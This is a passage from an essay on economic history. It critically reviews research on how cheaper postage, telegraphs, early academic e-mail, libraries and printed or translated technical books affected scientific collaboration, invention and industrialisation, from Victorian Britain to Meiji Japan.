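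In 1837 the reformer Rowland Hill proposed a low flat rate, which the sender would pay in advance with a stamp. Parliament agreed in 1839. After a brief trial at four pence, the Post Office began to carry any letter of up to half an ounce anywhere in the country for one penny. The three-sheet letter to Edinburgh now cost two pence. The number of letters rose from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840 and 312 million in 1850. Hill had expected the extra letters to make up for the lower price, but the Post Office's net revenue stayed below its old level throughout the following decade.

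Scientists wrote many letters. More than 4,900 survive from the correspondence of Michael Faraday, who worked on electromagnetism. John Henslow, a botanist who had taught Charles Darwin, sent farmers in Suffolk 100 copies of a schedule of agricultural experiments to try, and then had to answer their replies. In 1843 he told Hill, the man behind the penny post, that he could never have kept up this correspondence without it. Praise addressed to Hill isn't neutral, but Henslow's scheme is a good example of something that was impractical at the old prices.

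The reform is a useful natural experiment because people had few other ways to communicate over long distances. The public made little use of the telegraph until the mid-1850s. Postage also fell much more between distant towns than between neighbouring ones, so researchers can compare the two.

### Whom scientists cited

Hanlon and colleagues first looked at citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the leading British scientific journal, from 1830 to 1849. Authors at the time cited people, often just by printing a surname in capitals, and seldom named a particular publication. So the researchers had to work out who each person was and where he lived. They found 1,251 citations to living scientists where both the author and the cited scientist were in Great Britain. They then matched each scientist to one of 618 post offices and calculated the old postage between those offices along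 the mail roads.

Suppose authors in Manchester cited scientists in Liverpool and Exeter twice each before 1840, and afterwards cited those in Liverpool twice and those in Exeter four times. Postage to Exeter had fallen by more, so this would count as evidence that cheaper postage increased citations. If citations to both towns had doubled, that would not count as evidence, because Manchester's authors might just have published more. The method also allows for towns whose scientists became better known.

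In the decade before the reform, doubling the postage between two towns went with about 56 percent fewer citations. In the decade after it, the same difference in the old postage went with only about 22 percent fewer. These figures come from two coefficients. The first, −1.198, measures how steeply citations fell as postage rose before 1840, and the second, 0.834, measures how much of that slope disappeared afterwards:

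0.834 / 1.198 = 0.70

The reform therefore removed about 70 percent of the fall in citations that was associated with distance-based postage. Hanlon and colleagues think the remaining 30 percent reflects other disadvantages of distance.

The 70 percent figure is imprecise. The second coefficient has a standard error of 0.341, so the share removed could be anywhere from 14 to 100 percent. The result holds when the researchers compare each pair of towns only with its own past, but this leaves just 345 observations, because most pairs had no citations, or the same number in both decades, and drop out.

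Railways are another possible explanation. Britain built most of its main lines in these two decades, and they saved the most time on long routes, which also had the highest postage. The main citation estimates do not adjust for easier travel between each pair of towns. Some of the new long-distance citations may have come from scientists who had met in person.

The citation result also can't show that scientists produced more, because it is designed to measure only how the citations made by an author's town were divided between near and distant places, not whether their total number changed.

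### Patents outside London

To find out whether cheap letters led to more invention, Hanlon and colleagues turned to 7,172 patents filed in England and Wales between 1830 and 1849. A patent belongs to one town, so they needed a single number for how much each town gained from the reform. They calculated what they call letter market access, which adds up all the other towns that residents could write to:

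access = sum over other towns of (pull × travel cost^−1.29 × postage^−1.54)

A town's pull is its tendency to attract letters, which depends on its population and how close it is to other large places. The researchers estimated the exponents from the letters that 579 towns sent to London during one week in January 1838. They estimated the effect of postage by comparing towns just on either side of a distance at which the price rose by a penny.

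With an exponent of 1.54, a town that used to cost 4 pence to write to counts about eight times as much once the price falls to a penny, and one that used to cost 9 pence counts about 30 times as much. The places that gained most were therefore those whose likely correspondents lived far away. But the exponent comes from only 98 towns and has a standard error of 0.89, so the measure of each town's gain is uncertain.

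Towns whose access improved more went on to produce more patents. Hanlon and colleagues report that an improvement larger by one standard deviation, a measure of how much towns differ, led to 0.075 to 0.114 more patents per town over the decade. They put this at 2.2 to 3.3 percent of the average before the reform.

This conversion looks like a mistake. The paper uses a Poisson model, a standard method for counts, in which a coefficient normally gives the change in the logarithm of the expected count. If so, the coefficients of 0.075 and 0.114 imply an increase of about 8 to 12 percent. The paper's figures for additional citations seem to contain the same mistake, but the 70 percent figure does not depend on the conversion.

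Under either reading, the evidence is fairly weak. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, so chance alone would produce a result this strong in up to one study in ten. Without adjusting for population, transport and distance from London, the coefficient is 0.029 and could easily be zero. Other ways of calculating access give coefficients as high as 0.44. Cheap postage probably increased patenting, but the estimated increase depends heavily on how the researchers measured access.

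The study leaves out London, which produced far more patents than any other place and whose inventors could meet in person. It also misses unpatented inventions. In 1830 patent fees were at least four times annual output per person, so a country mechanic with a modest improvement had little reason to file for a patent.

### Earlier letters

The English government opened its postal network to the public in 1635. *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2026) studies about 56,000 letters by roughly 9,000 correspondents from 1570 to 1769. It finds that the opening led to substantially more correspondence, especially between scholars and professionals, and to more letters about useful knowledge. Using biographies, it also finds effects on innovation. In Koschnick's study of English titles, practical works began to benefit from theory only around 1740, so scholars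 and practical people could have been writing to each other by public post for a century before this exchange showed in their books.

In *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*, Melillo, Pascali and colleagues (2026) divided Europe into 1,453 areas and found out when each received its first letter from a member of the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who corresponded across borders in the 17th and 18th centuries. About three decades after the first letter, the number of inventors in an area had nearly doubled, as had the number of applied scientists, such as engineers and cartographers.

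Areas with promising scholars would have attracted letters anyway, so Melillo and colleagues looked for a cause of first contact unrelated to local talent, and used the family ties of aristocrats. Suppose that when a nobleman in Saxony was born, his cousin already corresponded with the network. If a new postal route later shortened the distance between them, the nobleman became more likely to receive a letter himself. The researchers used such changes to predict when each area joined, and controlled separately for the quality of its postal service. Their estimate therefore measures the effect of joining the network, not the effect of better post by itself.

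A near-doubling is far larger than any effect found for the Penny Post. One reason may be that a town's first contact with a scholarly network matters more than making an existing correspondence cheaper. But the records may exaggerate the effect. The letters come from a digital edition that concentrates on leading Enlightenment figures, and the scientists and inventors come from a database built on Wikipedia and Wikidata. An engineer who lived near one of Voltaire's correspondents may be easier for historians to find. However, the growth in applied scientists was associated with letters on scientific and technical subjects and not with letters on religion or philosophy, which supports the idea that people learned from the letters.

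Studies that simply compare places with and without post offices are harder to interpret. Hanlon and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson, which found that parts of the United States with more post offices later produced more patents. But a post office was also a sign that the federal government worked well there, which could have encouraged invention in other ways.

### What a telegram could carry

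The telegraph sent words much faster than ships could carry them, but it was expensive and could not send objects. *Spinning the Web* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2018) uses the cotton trade to study how much this limitation mattered. Britain dominated world exports of cotton yarn, plain cloth and finished cloth, which was dyed, printed or embroidered. A merchant could order yarn by telegram in a few words, because a standard number described its fineness. Plain cloth required several details, such as its width and weave. Words were little use for finished cloth, so merchants continued to send samples by ship.

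Countries that got a telegraph connection to London imported 10.6 percent more British yarn and 5.0 percent more plain cloth. For finished cloth, the estimated increase was 1.2 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The data cover 72 countries from 1845 to 1880.

Richer or faster-growing countries might have been connected first, so Juhász and Steinwender used the roughness of the sea floor to predict when each country would get a working cable. Engineers could not map the sea floor in detail, and cables across rough ground took longer to lay successfully. Juhász and Steinwender also checked whether yarn was more sensitive to any improvement in communication, in which case faster mail ships should also have helped yarn most. The estimates for mail ships were too imprecise to be conclusive, but they suggested that faster ships helped finished cloth more than yarn, as one would expect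 if ships carried the samples that cloth buyers needed.

Trade may have helped countries learn to spin yarn, although an increase in trade is not itself an increase in invention. Yarn imports rose for up to ten years after a country was connected and then began to decline, perhaps because local mills were replacing British yarn. By 1880, countries that had been connected for longer had added more mechanised spindles relative to their population. This pattern did not exist in 1845, before any of them were connected.

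The telegraph may have indirectly spread an existing technique, machine spinning, by increasing trade among people who could then learn it. Countries bought the machines from Britain, and merchants who had spent years importing yarn knew the product and the local customers. In Bombay, between 28 and 46 percent of the mill managers in a 1925 directory had names that matched merchants listed in 1886–87, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the names. Some firms had probably opened and closed in the 40 years between the lists.

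### E-mail between universities

BITNET, an early computer network for universities, began in 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale, and by 1990 it had connected 365 American universities. Researchers could send e-mail and files and join mailing lists on nearly 3,000 topics, including one for organic chemists looking for collaborators. Directors of computing centres usually decided when to join, so the date probably had little to do with how well a university's scientists were doing.

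Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, examined 16,495 papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. When two universities were both connected to the network, their researchers became about 40 to 50 percent more likely to publish together in a given year. Universities in the middle third by research funding gained most, mostly by working with top universities. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network allowed a division of labour, in which researchers at a top university might run an experiment with expensive equipment, then send the data to a colleague elsewhere for analysis.

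For these partnerships, the gain was largest when the two universities were close together, although e-mail saves more time and money over long distances. Researchers probably still needed to meet to come up with an idea, and could then use e-mail to carry it out. The number of papers published in the seven journals didn't grow over time, so the study shows a shift towards joint work but can't show whether engineers produced more.

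In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) compared patenting at universities that had joined BITNET, an early academic computer network, with patenting at those that would join later. They counted university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of each university. The two groups had followed similar trends before joining. After joining, a university gained an average of 0.3 patents a year for every 100,000 people in the area, or 34 percent of the average among connected universities. A Poisson model, which estimates the proportional change directly, puts the increase at only 11 percent. Wernsdorf and colleagues attribute the larger figure partly to the many universities that hardly patented at all.

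The extra patents fit what one would expect from a network for scientists. They came mainly from teams with at least one new member, and all cited scientific articles or other patents that cited such articles. They drew mostly on patents by inventors near other connected universities. In less densely populated areas, universities gained 0.58 patents per 100,000 people, compared with 0.05 in cities, where inventors already had many potential collaborators nearby.

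The quality of the average patent fell. After a university joined, its patents received about 13 percent fewer citations each. This matters for the total benefit. If a typical university had 11 percent more patents and each received 13 percent fewer citations, its total citations would have fallen slightly:

1.11 × 0.87 = 0.97

But Wernsdorf and colleagues also measured total citations directly, and these rose by about 1.4 per 100,000 people. BITNET clearly increased the number of patents, but its effect on their combined value is less certain because the two calculations differ in how much weight they give to universities that patent a lot.

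Company inventors without university ties had no access to BITNET, and Wernsdorf and colleagues found no significant change in their patents. If a local boom had caused the increase at universities, nearby companies should have benefited too. However, the estimate for companies is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one at universities.

### When only access changed

A new network lets people talk, find partners and send files, so it is hard to tell which of these helps invention. Libraries and reprints are simpler cases because the knowledge has already been published and only access to it changes.

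Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in the United States. *Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) found that patenting rose by 7 to 11 percent in the 20 years after a town received a library. The study compared these towns with others that had qualified and applied for a grant but never built a library. According to an earlier version, *‘Novel’ Ideas* (2019), the comparison towns had received preliminary approval and then turned Carnegie down.

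This is a much better comparison than one with towns that never wanted a library. Even so, towns that turned down a library may have had money troubles or quarrelling leaders, either of which could also discourage inventors. A library also gives people with similar interests a place to meet, so some of the gain may not have come from books.

Inventors who receive a patent have to publish a description of the invention, but before the internet, few people lived near a collection of these documents. The US patent office began expanding its network of patent libraries after 1975. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2018) found that local patenting rose by 17 percent after a library opened, compared with control regions. The published version gives a range of 8 to 20 percent.

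Inventors near the new libraries made more use of ideas from outside their region, and the gain was largest in technologies where patents are more informative. Both findings suggest that people were reading the patents. If the libraries had only made patenting more fashionable, the gain should not have depended on how informative the patents were.

During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the copyright holders' permission, which made the books much cheaper. Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that researchers cited these books more often after that. Swiss books served as a comparison, because Switzerland was neutral and its publishers kept their copyrights. The increase came from scientists at less affluent institutions, as one would expect if price had been keeping them from the books.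 Citations show that scientists used the books, but without the reprints they might have used other sources.

The First World War made it harder for scientists to access research from abroad. Scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers lost contact in 1914, and Allied scientists boycotted their former colleagues after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, did less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

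Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Access to a few outstanding papers may therefore matter more than access to many ordinary ones. Most other wartime disruptions, such as military service and lost funding, should have affected both groups in a country. The study can't fully separate the effect of losing foreign papers from that of losing contact with foreign colleagues, since the war and boycott cut off both.

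### How large are the effects?

The table lists the results that researchers have quantified. Excluding the Republic of Letters, most gains in patents are between 2 and 20 percent.

| Study | Place and period | What changed | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanlon and colleagues | Great Britain, 1830–1849 | Penny Post | Citations between scientists in different towns | About 70% of the fall that went with postage disappeared |
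| Hanlon and colleagues | England and Wales without London, 1830–1849 | Penny Post | Patents, for a gain in access larger by one standard deviation | 2.2–3.3% more as reported; about 8–12% more as log points |
| Melillo and colleagues | Europe, 1600–1850 | First letter from the Republic of Letters | Applied scientists and inventors after about 30 years | Nearly doubled |
| Juhász and Steinwender | 72 countries, 1845–1880 | Telegraph connection to London | Imports of British cotton | Yarn 10.6% more; plain cloth 5.0% more; finished cloth 1.2% more (not significant) |
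| Agrawal and Goldfarb | US universities, 1981–1991 | BITNET | Joint papers between universities | 40–50% more |
| Wernsdorf and colleagues | US universities, 1981–1990 | BITNET | University patents per person | 11% or 34% more, depending on the model |
| Wernsdorf and colleagues | US universities, 1981–1990 | BITNET | Citations per university patent | 13% fewer |
| Berkes and Nencka | US towns, libraries funded 1883–1919 | Carnegie library | Patents over 20 years | 7–11% more |
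| *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* | US regions, after 1975 | Patent library | Local patents | 8–20% more |

These percentages are not directly comparable. A library either exists or doesn't, but postage became cheaper in every British town, so the Penny Post study compares towns that gained more with towns that gained less. Its estimate therefore leaves out any benefit that all towns shared equally.

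Publication bias could make the typical effect look larger than it is. Suppose cheaper access raises patenting by 5 percent, and many researchers estimate this effect with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Only about one study in six would find a significant increase, and those studies would report an average of about 12 percent. If only those studies were published, readers would think the effect was more than twice its true size. This is a concern for the penny-post estimates for patents, which are barely significant.

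Researchers do sometimes publish results that show no effect. Forman and van Zeebroeck, for example, found that basic internet access did not make company inventors more productive. Wernsdorf and colleagues, who cite this study, suggest that companies in the later years it covers already had other cheap ways to communicate, so the internet reduced their costs less than BITNET had reduced universities' costs. That would also explain why the first connection to a scholarly network seems to matter so much.

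Some of the gains may only have moved from one place to another, as with city growth after printing. For instance, a university that joins a network may find it easier to hire inventors from one that hasn't.

The BITNET patents offer some evidence of new knowledge, because the increase came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the region or to American patents altogether. But these patents were also more similar overall to earlier ones, so many may have been modest additions to existing work. And although connected places produced more patents, research as a whole did not become more productive in the internet age.

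### Can easier searching narrow science?

In 2008 the sociologist James Evans argued that putting journals online had led scientists to draw on a smaller range of work. His *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* used a database of 34 million articles. As more journal issues became available online, authors cited newer articles and fewer distinct ones, and more of their citations went to a few journals and papers.

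Evans's explanation is that people find papers differently online than in a library. Someone leafing through a bound volume comes across articles on other subjects and may find an unexpected connection. A search engine leads directly to the relevant papers, and links lead from those to the papers most often cited. Scientists may then agree sooner and overlook alternatives, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game.

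*The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009), a reply to Evans by Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, found that citations had become more widely spread over time. A larger share of papers received at least one citation, and it took a larger share of papers to account for half or four-fifths of all citations. This is strong evidence that science as a whole had not narrowed, but it doesn't quite refute Evans, who tried to isolate the effect of online access from other trends. Online access could have slowed the spread of citations even as other changes, such as longer reference lists, increased it.

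In *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?* (2015), McCabe and Snyder found that putting economics and business journals online had no effect on citations on average, although articles on one platform, JSTOR, gained about 10 percent. Earlier researchers had reported very large increases, but these disappeared once McCabe and Snyder allowed for differences in the quality of the articles. Their results cover only two fields, and citations could have shifted from some articles to others without changing the average.

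Even if Evans is right about what authors cite, a shorter or more recent list of references isn't necessarily a loss, since authors may have replaced papers that happened to be on their shelves with better ones. Showing that science suffered would require evidence that the neglected papers contained something useful. Patent libraries seem to have widened inventors' reading by giving them ideas from outside their own region. Easier access probably broadens people's reading most when they previously had little to read, and is more likely to narrow it when they already have more than they can read and all rely on the same search tool.

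## Why did cheap books not spread industrial skills everywhere?

China and Korea printed books centuries before Europe, but neither industrialised early. Cheap printing makes a text easier to copy, but someone still has to find it worthwhile to print practical instructions in a language workshop owners can read, and readers still have to learn the skills the instructions leave out. The best-studied attempt to solve the language problem is Japan's after 1870. Japanese industries with the most to learn from British technology soon grew unusually fast, but Japan was also building schools and hiring foreign instructors, so it is hard to say how much of this growth was due to books.

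### China and Korea

Chinese printers usually carved a whole page into a block of wood. Movable type uses separate pieces that a printer can rearrange for the next page. European printers could set almost any text with a hundred or so different pieces, while a Chinese printer needed thousands. The Chinese script may therefore have kept printers from using the better technology, and this may be why China produced far fewer books than Europe.

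*The great divergence and the economics of printing* (Angeles, 2016) disputes that woodblocks made printing in China more expensive. Its economic model suggests that commercial printers there were right to prefer blocks to movable type. The model also predicts when they would use movable type, and its predictions closely match the cases in which they did. One advantage of blocks was that printers could store them and print a few more copies whenever somebody ordered some. European printers had to reuse their type, so they had to guess in advance how many copies would sell.

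If printing costs did not limit the number of books, something else must have. medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840* summarises a comparison by the legal scholar Ting Xu, who concludes that central censorship probably slowed the growth of education and skills in China. European authorities tried to censor books too, and in 1515 Pope Leo X forbade printing any book without the Church's permission. But Hippe (2015), in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West and not in the East?*, notes that enforcement was often lax, even in Italy, and that printers eagerly sold to foreign markets. A text banned in one European state could be published in another, but evading a ban was much harder within a single empire.

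Korea helps test whether the script mattered, because it had both metal type and an alphabet before Gutenberg. According to Hippe, Korean demand for books grew with the civil service examinations, which began in the 10th century, and with the spread of Buddhism. In 1127 imports from China nearly stopped when the Chinese government fled south, and a struggle for the Korean throne destroyed part of the royal library. Korea had little of the wood that Chinese printers carved, but plenty of metal and skilled metalworkers. Koreans probably began to cast type before the Mongols invaded in 1231, about two centuries before Gutenberg.

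The Korean alphabet followed in 1443. It could have made typesetting much easier, but educated Koreans continued to write in classical Chinese, effectively a foreign language that took years to master. The government did much of the printing, and its schools prepared students for examinations rather than trade. Confucians also disapproved of selling books for profit. Korean printers therefore had much less financial reason than printers in Venice to find out what merchants wanted to read.

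This explanation is plausible, but Hippe compares a few regions that differed in many ways. Korea does at least show that the right equipment was not enough.

### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

Nobody has found the two decrees that, according to many histories, banned printing in Arabic script in the Ottoman Empire. Sultan Bayezid II is said to have issued the ban in 1485, and his son Selim I to have renewed it in 1515 on pain of death. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, write that a Turkish historical journal mentioned such a decree in 1911. In 1916 a critic pointed out in the same journal that the Ottoman archives hold no decrees from before 1553.

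Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story of an Ottoman ban on printing to a rumour in early modern Europe. Ottoman writers took it up in the 19th century, and historians repeated it in the 20th. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that Europeans were trying to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the claims unfounded, and notes that Arabic books printed in Europe were on sale in the empire.

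Coşgel and colleagues accept that the decrees are doubtful but still think printing was severely restricted. Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, so the technology was available, but both groups printed in their own alphabets. In 1726 the sultan allowed İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner to print in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script. The decree promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and would "not again be hidden".

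That wording suggests that something had hindered printing. However, Müteferrika received an exclusive right to print, and European rulers also granted such rights without having banned printing first. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the decree to 1727 and notes that it lists about ten benefits of printing. The decree might have been meant to win over doubters as much as to lift a prohibition.

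Coşgel and colleagues argue that the sultan restricted printing because he needed religious support. Suppose his subjects produce goods worth 100 million coins a year and he collects 10 percent, or 10 million. Printing raises production to 105 million, but it weakens the religious scholars who teach people to accept his rule, so he can collect only 9 percent, or 9.45 million. Guns, by contrast, made it easier to collect taxes, and the Ottomans adopted them within decades. European rulers had less to fear from printing because they already depended less on the Church.

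The comparison with guns is good evidence that the Ottomans didn't simply dislike new technology. But the theory explains why a sultan would restrict printing, and we don't know how much any sultan did so. If few people wanted printed books, there would have been little printing even without restrictions.

The small number of books printed after 1726 suggests that weak demand was a large part of the problem. Müteferrika published 17 before he fell ill in 1743, and other printers added only 16 by the end of the century. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at only 2 or 3 percent even around 1800, though nobody has measured it reliably, and wages in Istanbul were well below those in north-western Europe. But Müteferrika could not print religious works, which were probably the easiest to sell, and a committee of scholars checked what he did print. Literacy might also have been higher if printing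 had started earlier. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* describes research that links the delay in printing to slower long-run development in Ottoman-ruled Europe, and it also treats the press as necessary but not sufficient.

### Did religious books have to come first?

The idea that the press succeeded because it spread useful knowledge does not explain who paid for the first presses. Printing technical books is profitable only if there is a lot of technical knowledge to print, but such knowledge grows slowly until people can exchange it cheaply.

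*Technology of Cultural Transmission I* (Hugh-Jones and Tvede, 2022) argues that much of the demand for early printed books came from religious readers. About 45 percent of the books printed in Italy before 1501 were religious, as were about 40 percent of the editions published in England from 1480 to 1640. The religious share of physical copies was probably higher, since religious works tended to have longer print runs. In 1530 there were 64,000 illegal copies of William Tyndale's New Testament in England.

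They also argue that these books made people more productive. Employers had few ways to supervise workers and complained of "eye-service", which meant working only while someone was watching. Sermons, catechisms and manuals of household conduct told readers to work hard, stay sober and keep their word. People read them over and over, often aloud to children and apprentices.

Hugh-Jones and Tvede built a model of this process. Each person divides their time between leisure, work, technical education and learning good habits. Technical education is useful only in modern production, while good habits also help in traditional production. Modern production requires a minimum amount of equipment per worker, so it is worthwhile only when workers are productive enough. For some parameter values, the economy remains traditional until better habits have made workers more productive, and people invest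 in technical education only after that.

Hugh-Jones and Tvede illustrate this theory with historical examples but do not test it. The first part is convincing, since religious customers clearly helped pay for early printing. But they also did so in China and Korea, where early printers produced many Buddhist texts, and industry did not follow for centuries. If religious print prepared Europe for industry, either its message or its readers must have been different from those in East Asia.

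The evidence that religious books made workers more productive is weaker still. In Dittmar and Seabold's study of printing in European cities, only merchants' manuals were reliably associated with growth. The Ottoman figures don't fit the theory well either. The authorities allowed religious printing in 1802, and output later rose sharply, but only 60 of the 278 books that six new presses published in the decade after 1831 were religious. The other 218 were on subjects that Müteferrika could have printed a century earlier, and the state backed many of them, including textbooks.

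### Technical books in Japanese

By 1870 there were many books in Chinese, Hindi and Turkish, but very few explained how to make anything. Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues for books on industry, technology, applied science, commerce and agriculture in 33 languages. They found that 84 percent of those published by 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

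Language was one obstacle, as the founding of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill shows. A Japanese lord had an English book on spinning but nobody who could translate it into Japanese. He sent it to Nagasaki, where a translator spent a year putting it into Dutch, which the lord's technical adviser could read. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired the adviser.

A French translator could write the English word "telegraph" as *télégraphe*, and readers would recognise the Greek roots. Japanese translators had to invent a word, and then other translators had to adopt the same one. In 1866 the translator Fukuzawa Yukichi coined *denshin* from the Chinese characters for "electric" and "message". Literate Japanese knew those characters, so they could easily remember what the word meant.

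The government's dictionaries helped to make such words standard. Its translation institute printed only 200 copies of an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, but followed with a larger print run in 1866. A dictionary with two to three times as many words appeared in the early 1870s. Writers introduced about 100 new Japanese words a year before the 1860s, about 500 a year after the first dictionary, and more than 1,000 a year after the larger one. There had been no such rise after American visitors demonstrated a locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, so seeing the machines evidently did not give people the words to write about them.

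Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase the finished book and sell that version for less. The government paid instead, and at least 74 percent of the known translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees.

From 1600 to 1860, the number of technical books in Japanese grew by 1.6 percent a year, doubling every 44 years. From 1870 to 1900, it grew by 8.8 percent a year, doubling every eight years. Japan's national library had 706 technical books in 1880 and 2,823 in 1890. Translations increased even faster, from 8 in all the years up to 1860 to 608 by 1900.

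Japan's exports changed at almost the same time. Until 1883, about three-quarters or more were raw materials and farm products. The share of manufactured goods tripled between 1883 and 1896 and stayed at about 60 percent until the Second World War. No other country in the study had such a large increase between 1880 and 1910. Growth in income per person also rose, from 0.6 percent a year in 1870–1885 to 1.4 percent in 1885–1900.

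### Which industries had the most to learn?

Much else changed in Japan in those years, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They used the wording of technical manuals and British patents to measure how much each industry had to learn.

They collected 460 English-language books, mostly technical manuals from the mid-19th century, and matched them to industries. They then compared the words in each industry's manuals with the words in short summaries of all British patents from 1780 to 1852. Words that appear in nearly every text count for little. The measure, called cosine similarity, is

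similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A and B are lists of how often each word appears in the two texts. To calculate A · B, one multiplies the two numbers for each word and adds the results. The length |A| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in A.

For example, suppose only the words "spindle", "engine" and "hearth" counted. If the patents used them 3, 4 and 0 times, and a spinning manual used them 4, 3 and 0 times, the similarity would be (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A charcoal manual that used only "hearth" would have a similarity of zero. Real scores are much lower because the texts share only some of their many thousands of words. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while charcoal, lead and spices were among the ten industries that scored 0.01 or less.

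Industries that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster, on average, over the roughly 25 years from the early 1880s to shortly before 1910. Export growth of 12 percent a year for that long would increase an industry's exports 17-fold, which is possible because many industries exported very little at first. Productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year would add up to a gain of about 35 percent.

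The table compares Japan with other regions. It shows how much faster growth was, in percentage points a year, in industries that scored one standard deviation higher. The third row is the sum of two of the researchers' estimates.

| Region | Export growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| All regions except Japan | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | 0.8 | 0.1 |
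| Regions speaking other languages, except Japan | −7.0 | −0.3 |

In regions without many technical books in their own language, exports shifted away from the industries that British inventions had changed most. Japan's exports had shifted the same way earlier, between 1875 and 1880. Between 1875 and 1890, how much British inventions had changed an industry made no clear difference to its export growth, but between 1875 and 1895 it had a clear positive effect.

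### How much of this was due to books?

The score measures how much an industry could learn from British inventions. Juhász and colleagues left out which manuals had been translated into Japanese, because officials might have chosen manuals for the industries they expected to succeed. So the result shows that industries with more to learn grew faster, but they may have learned in ways other than reading books.

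Foreign experts are another possible explanation. The government hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors or advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of training, or about four years each. It also paid for officials and students to go abroad. This help would have benefited cotton spinning far more than charcoal, so comparing industries can't separate its effect from that of books.

Schooling is another possible explanation. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890, and the share of girls from 15 to 72 percent. At least 40 percent of class time went to science. Juhász and colleagues argue that most major reforms were in place by 1875, too early to explain a sudden change in the mid-1880s. But schools take years to have an effect. A child who started when attendance became compulsory in 1872 would have been old enough to work in a factory by 1884,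 when the manufacturing share began to rise.

Books could also have taken time to affect industry, and it is not clear that they arrived early enough to explain Japan's export boom. In 1880 there were only half as many technical books in Japanese as there had been in Spanish in 1870. If the boom began in 1884, manufacturers had very little time to read the new books and build factories.

The comparison with Europe is also weaker than it first appears. Juhász and colleagues describe a pattern like Japan's in regions that spoke the four main technical languages. Those regions did much better than the rest of the world outside Japan, but their high-scoring industries grew only slightly faster than their other industries, probably because France and Germany had already adopted most of the technology by 1880 and had less left to gain. If so, their growth is weak evidence of what happens when a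 country first gets the books.

The results for Japan hold up in several other tests. They are similar with later British patents or American ones, and after leaving out either farming and mining or textiles. An industry's use of steam power doesn't explain them. But they come from only 71 industries, or 56 for productivity, and the score accounts for just 11 percent of the differences in export growth. The 95 percent range for the export estimate is about 6 to 19 percentage points.

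Juhász and colleagues conclude that cheap access to technical knowledge was probably necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. China supports the second point. It had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, after a large government effort to translate and publish them. Yet income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, and growth didn't speed up until after 1976. The researchers blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which is reasonable, but it means we can't use China to measure how much the books might have helped under better policies.

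The books probably helped Japan. For example, many cotton mills trained workers with translated catalogues and instructions from a British machine maker. I would treat the figures of 12 and 1.2 percentage points as estimates for the whole effort to learn Western technology, of which books were one part.

### What books could not carry

Even printers learned their trade mostly without books. Vannoccio Biringuccio's instructions for casting type, which Dittmar dates to 1540, appeared long after printers had carried the craft across Europe in person. Tacit knowledge can therefore spread quickly if the people who have it are willing to move.

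Governments knew that books alone could not teach these skills, and they competed for skilled workers. Hugh-Jones and Tvede note that early modern authorities encouraged whole communities of craftsmen to migrate. In Japan, an official who bought foreign equipment advised his government to acquire "a live machine", meaning an instructor, with each machine it bought. Foreign staff were expensive, costing Japan about 2 percent of all government spending in 1876.

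Most craftsmen learned through apprenticeship, and cheaper books did little to reduce the time a master had to spend teaching. A master spent the most time on an apprentice at the start, when the apprentice was least useful, and recovered the expense from the apprentice's later work. If the apprentice left early, the master lost money. Masters therefore had good reason to limit whom they taught, and guilds guarded their members' knowledge.

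In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr argue that Europe pulled ahead partly because its apprentices could learn from a wider range of people. In their model, the young learn by working beside their elders, and institutions determine which ones they can learn from. In a clan, apprentices learn only from relatives, so a better technique may never leave the family that discovered it. European guilds let apprentices train with unrelated masters, and many then travelled as journeymen and worked for other masters. In Henrich's formula, this increases N, the number of people who can learn from one another, without any printing. As with Hugh-Jones and Tvede, the argument rests mainly on a model and historical examples.

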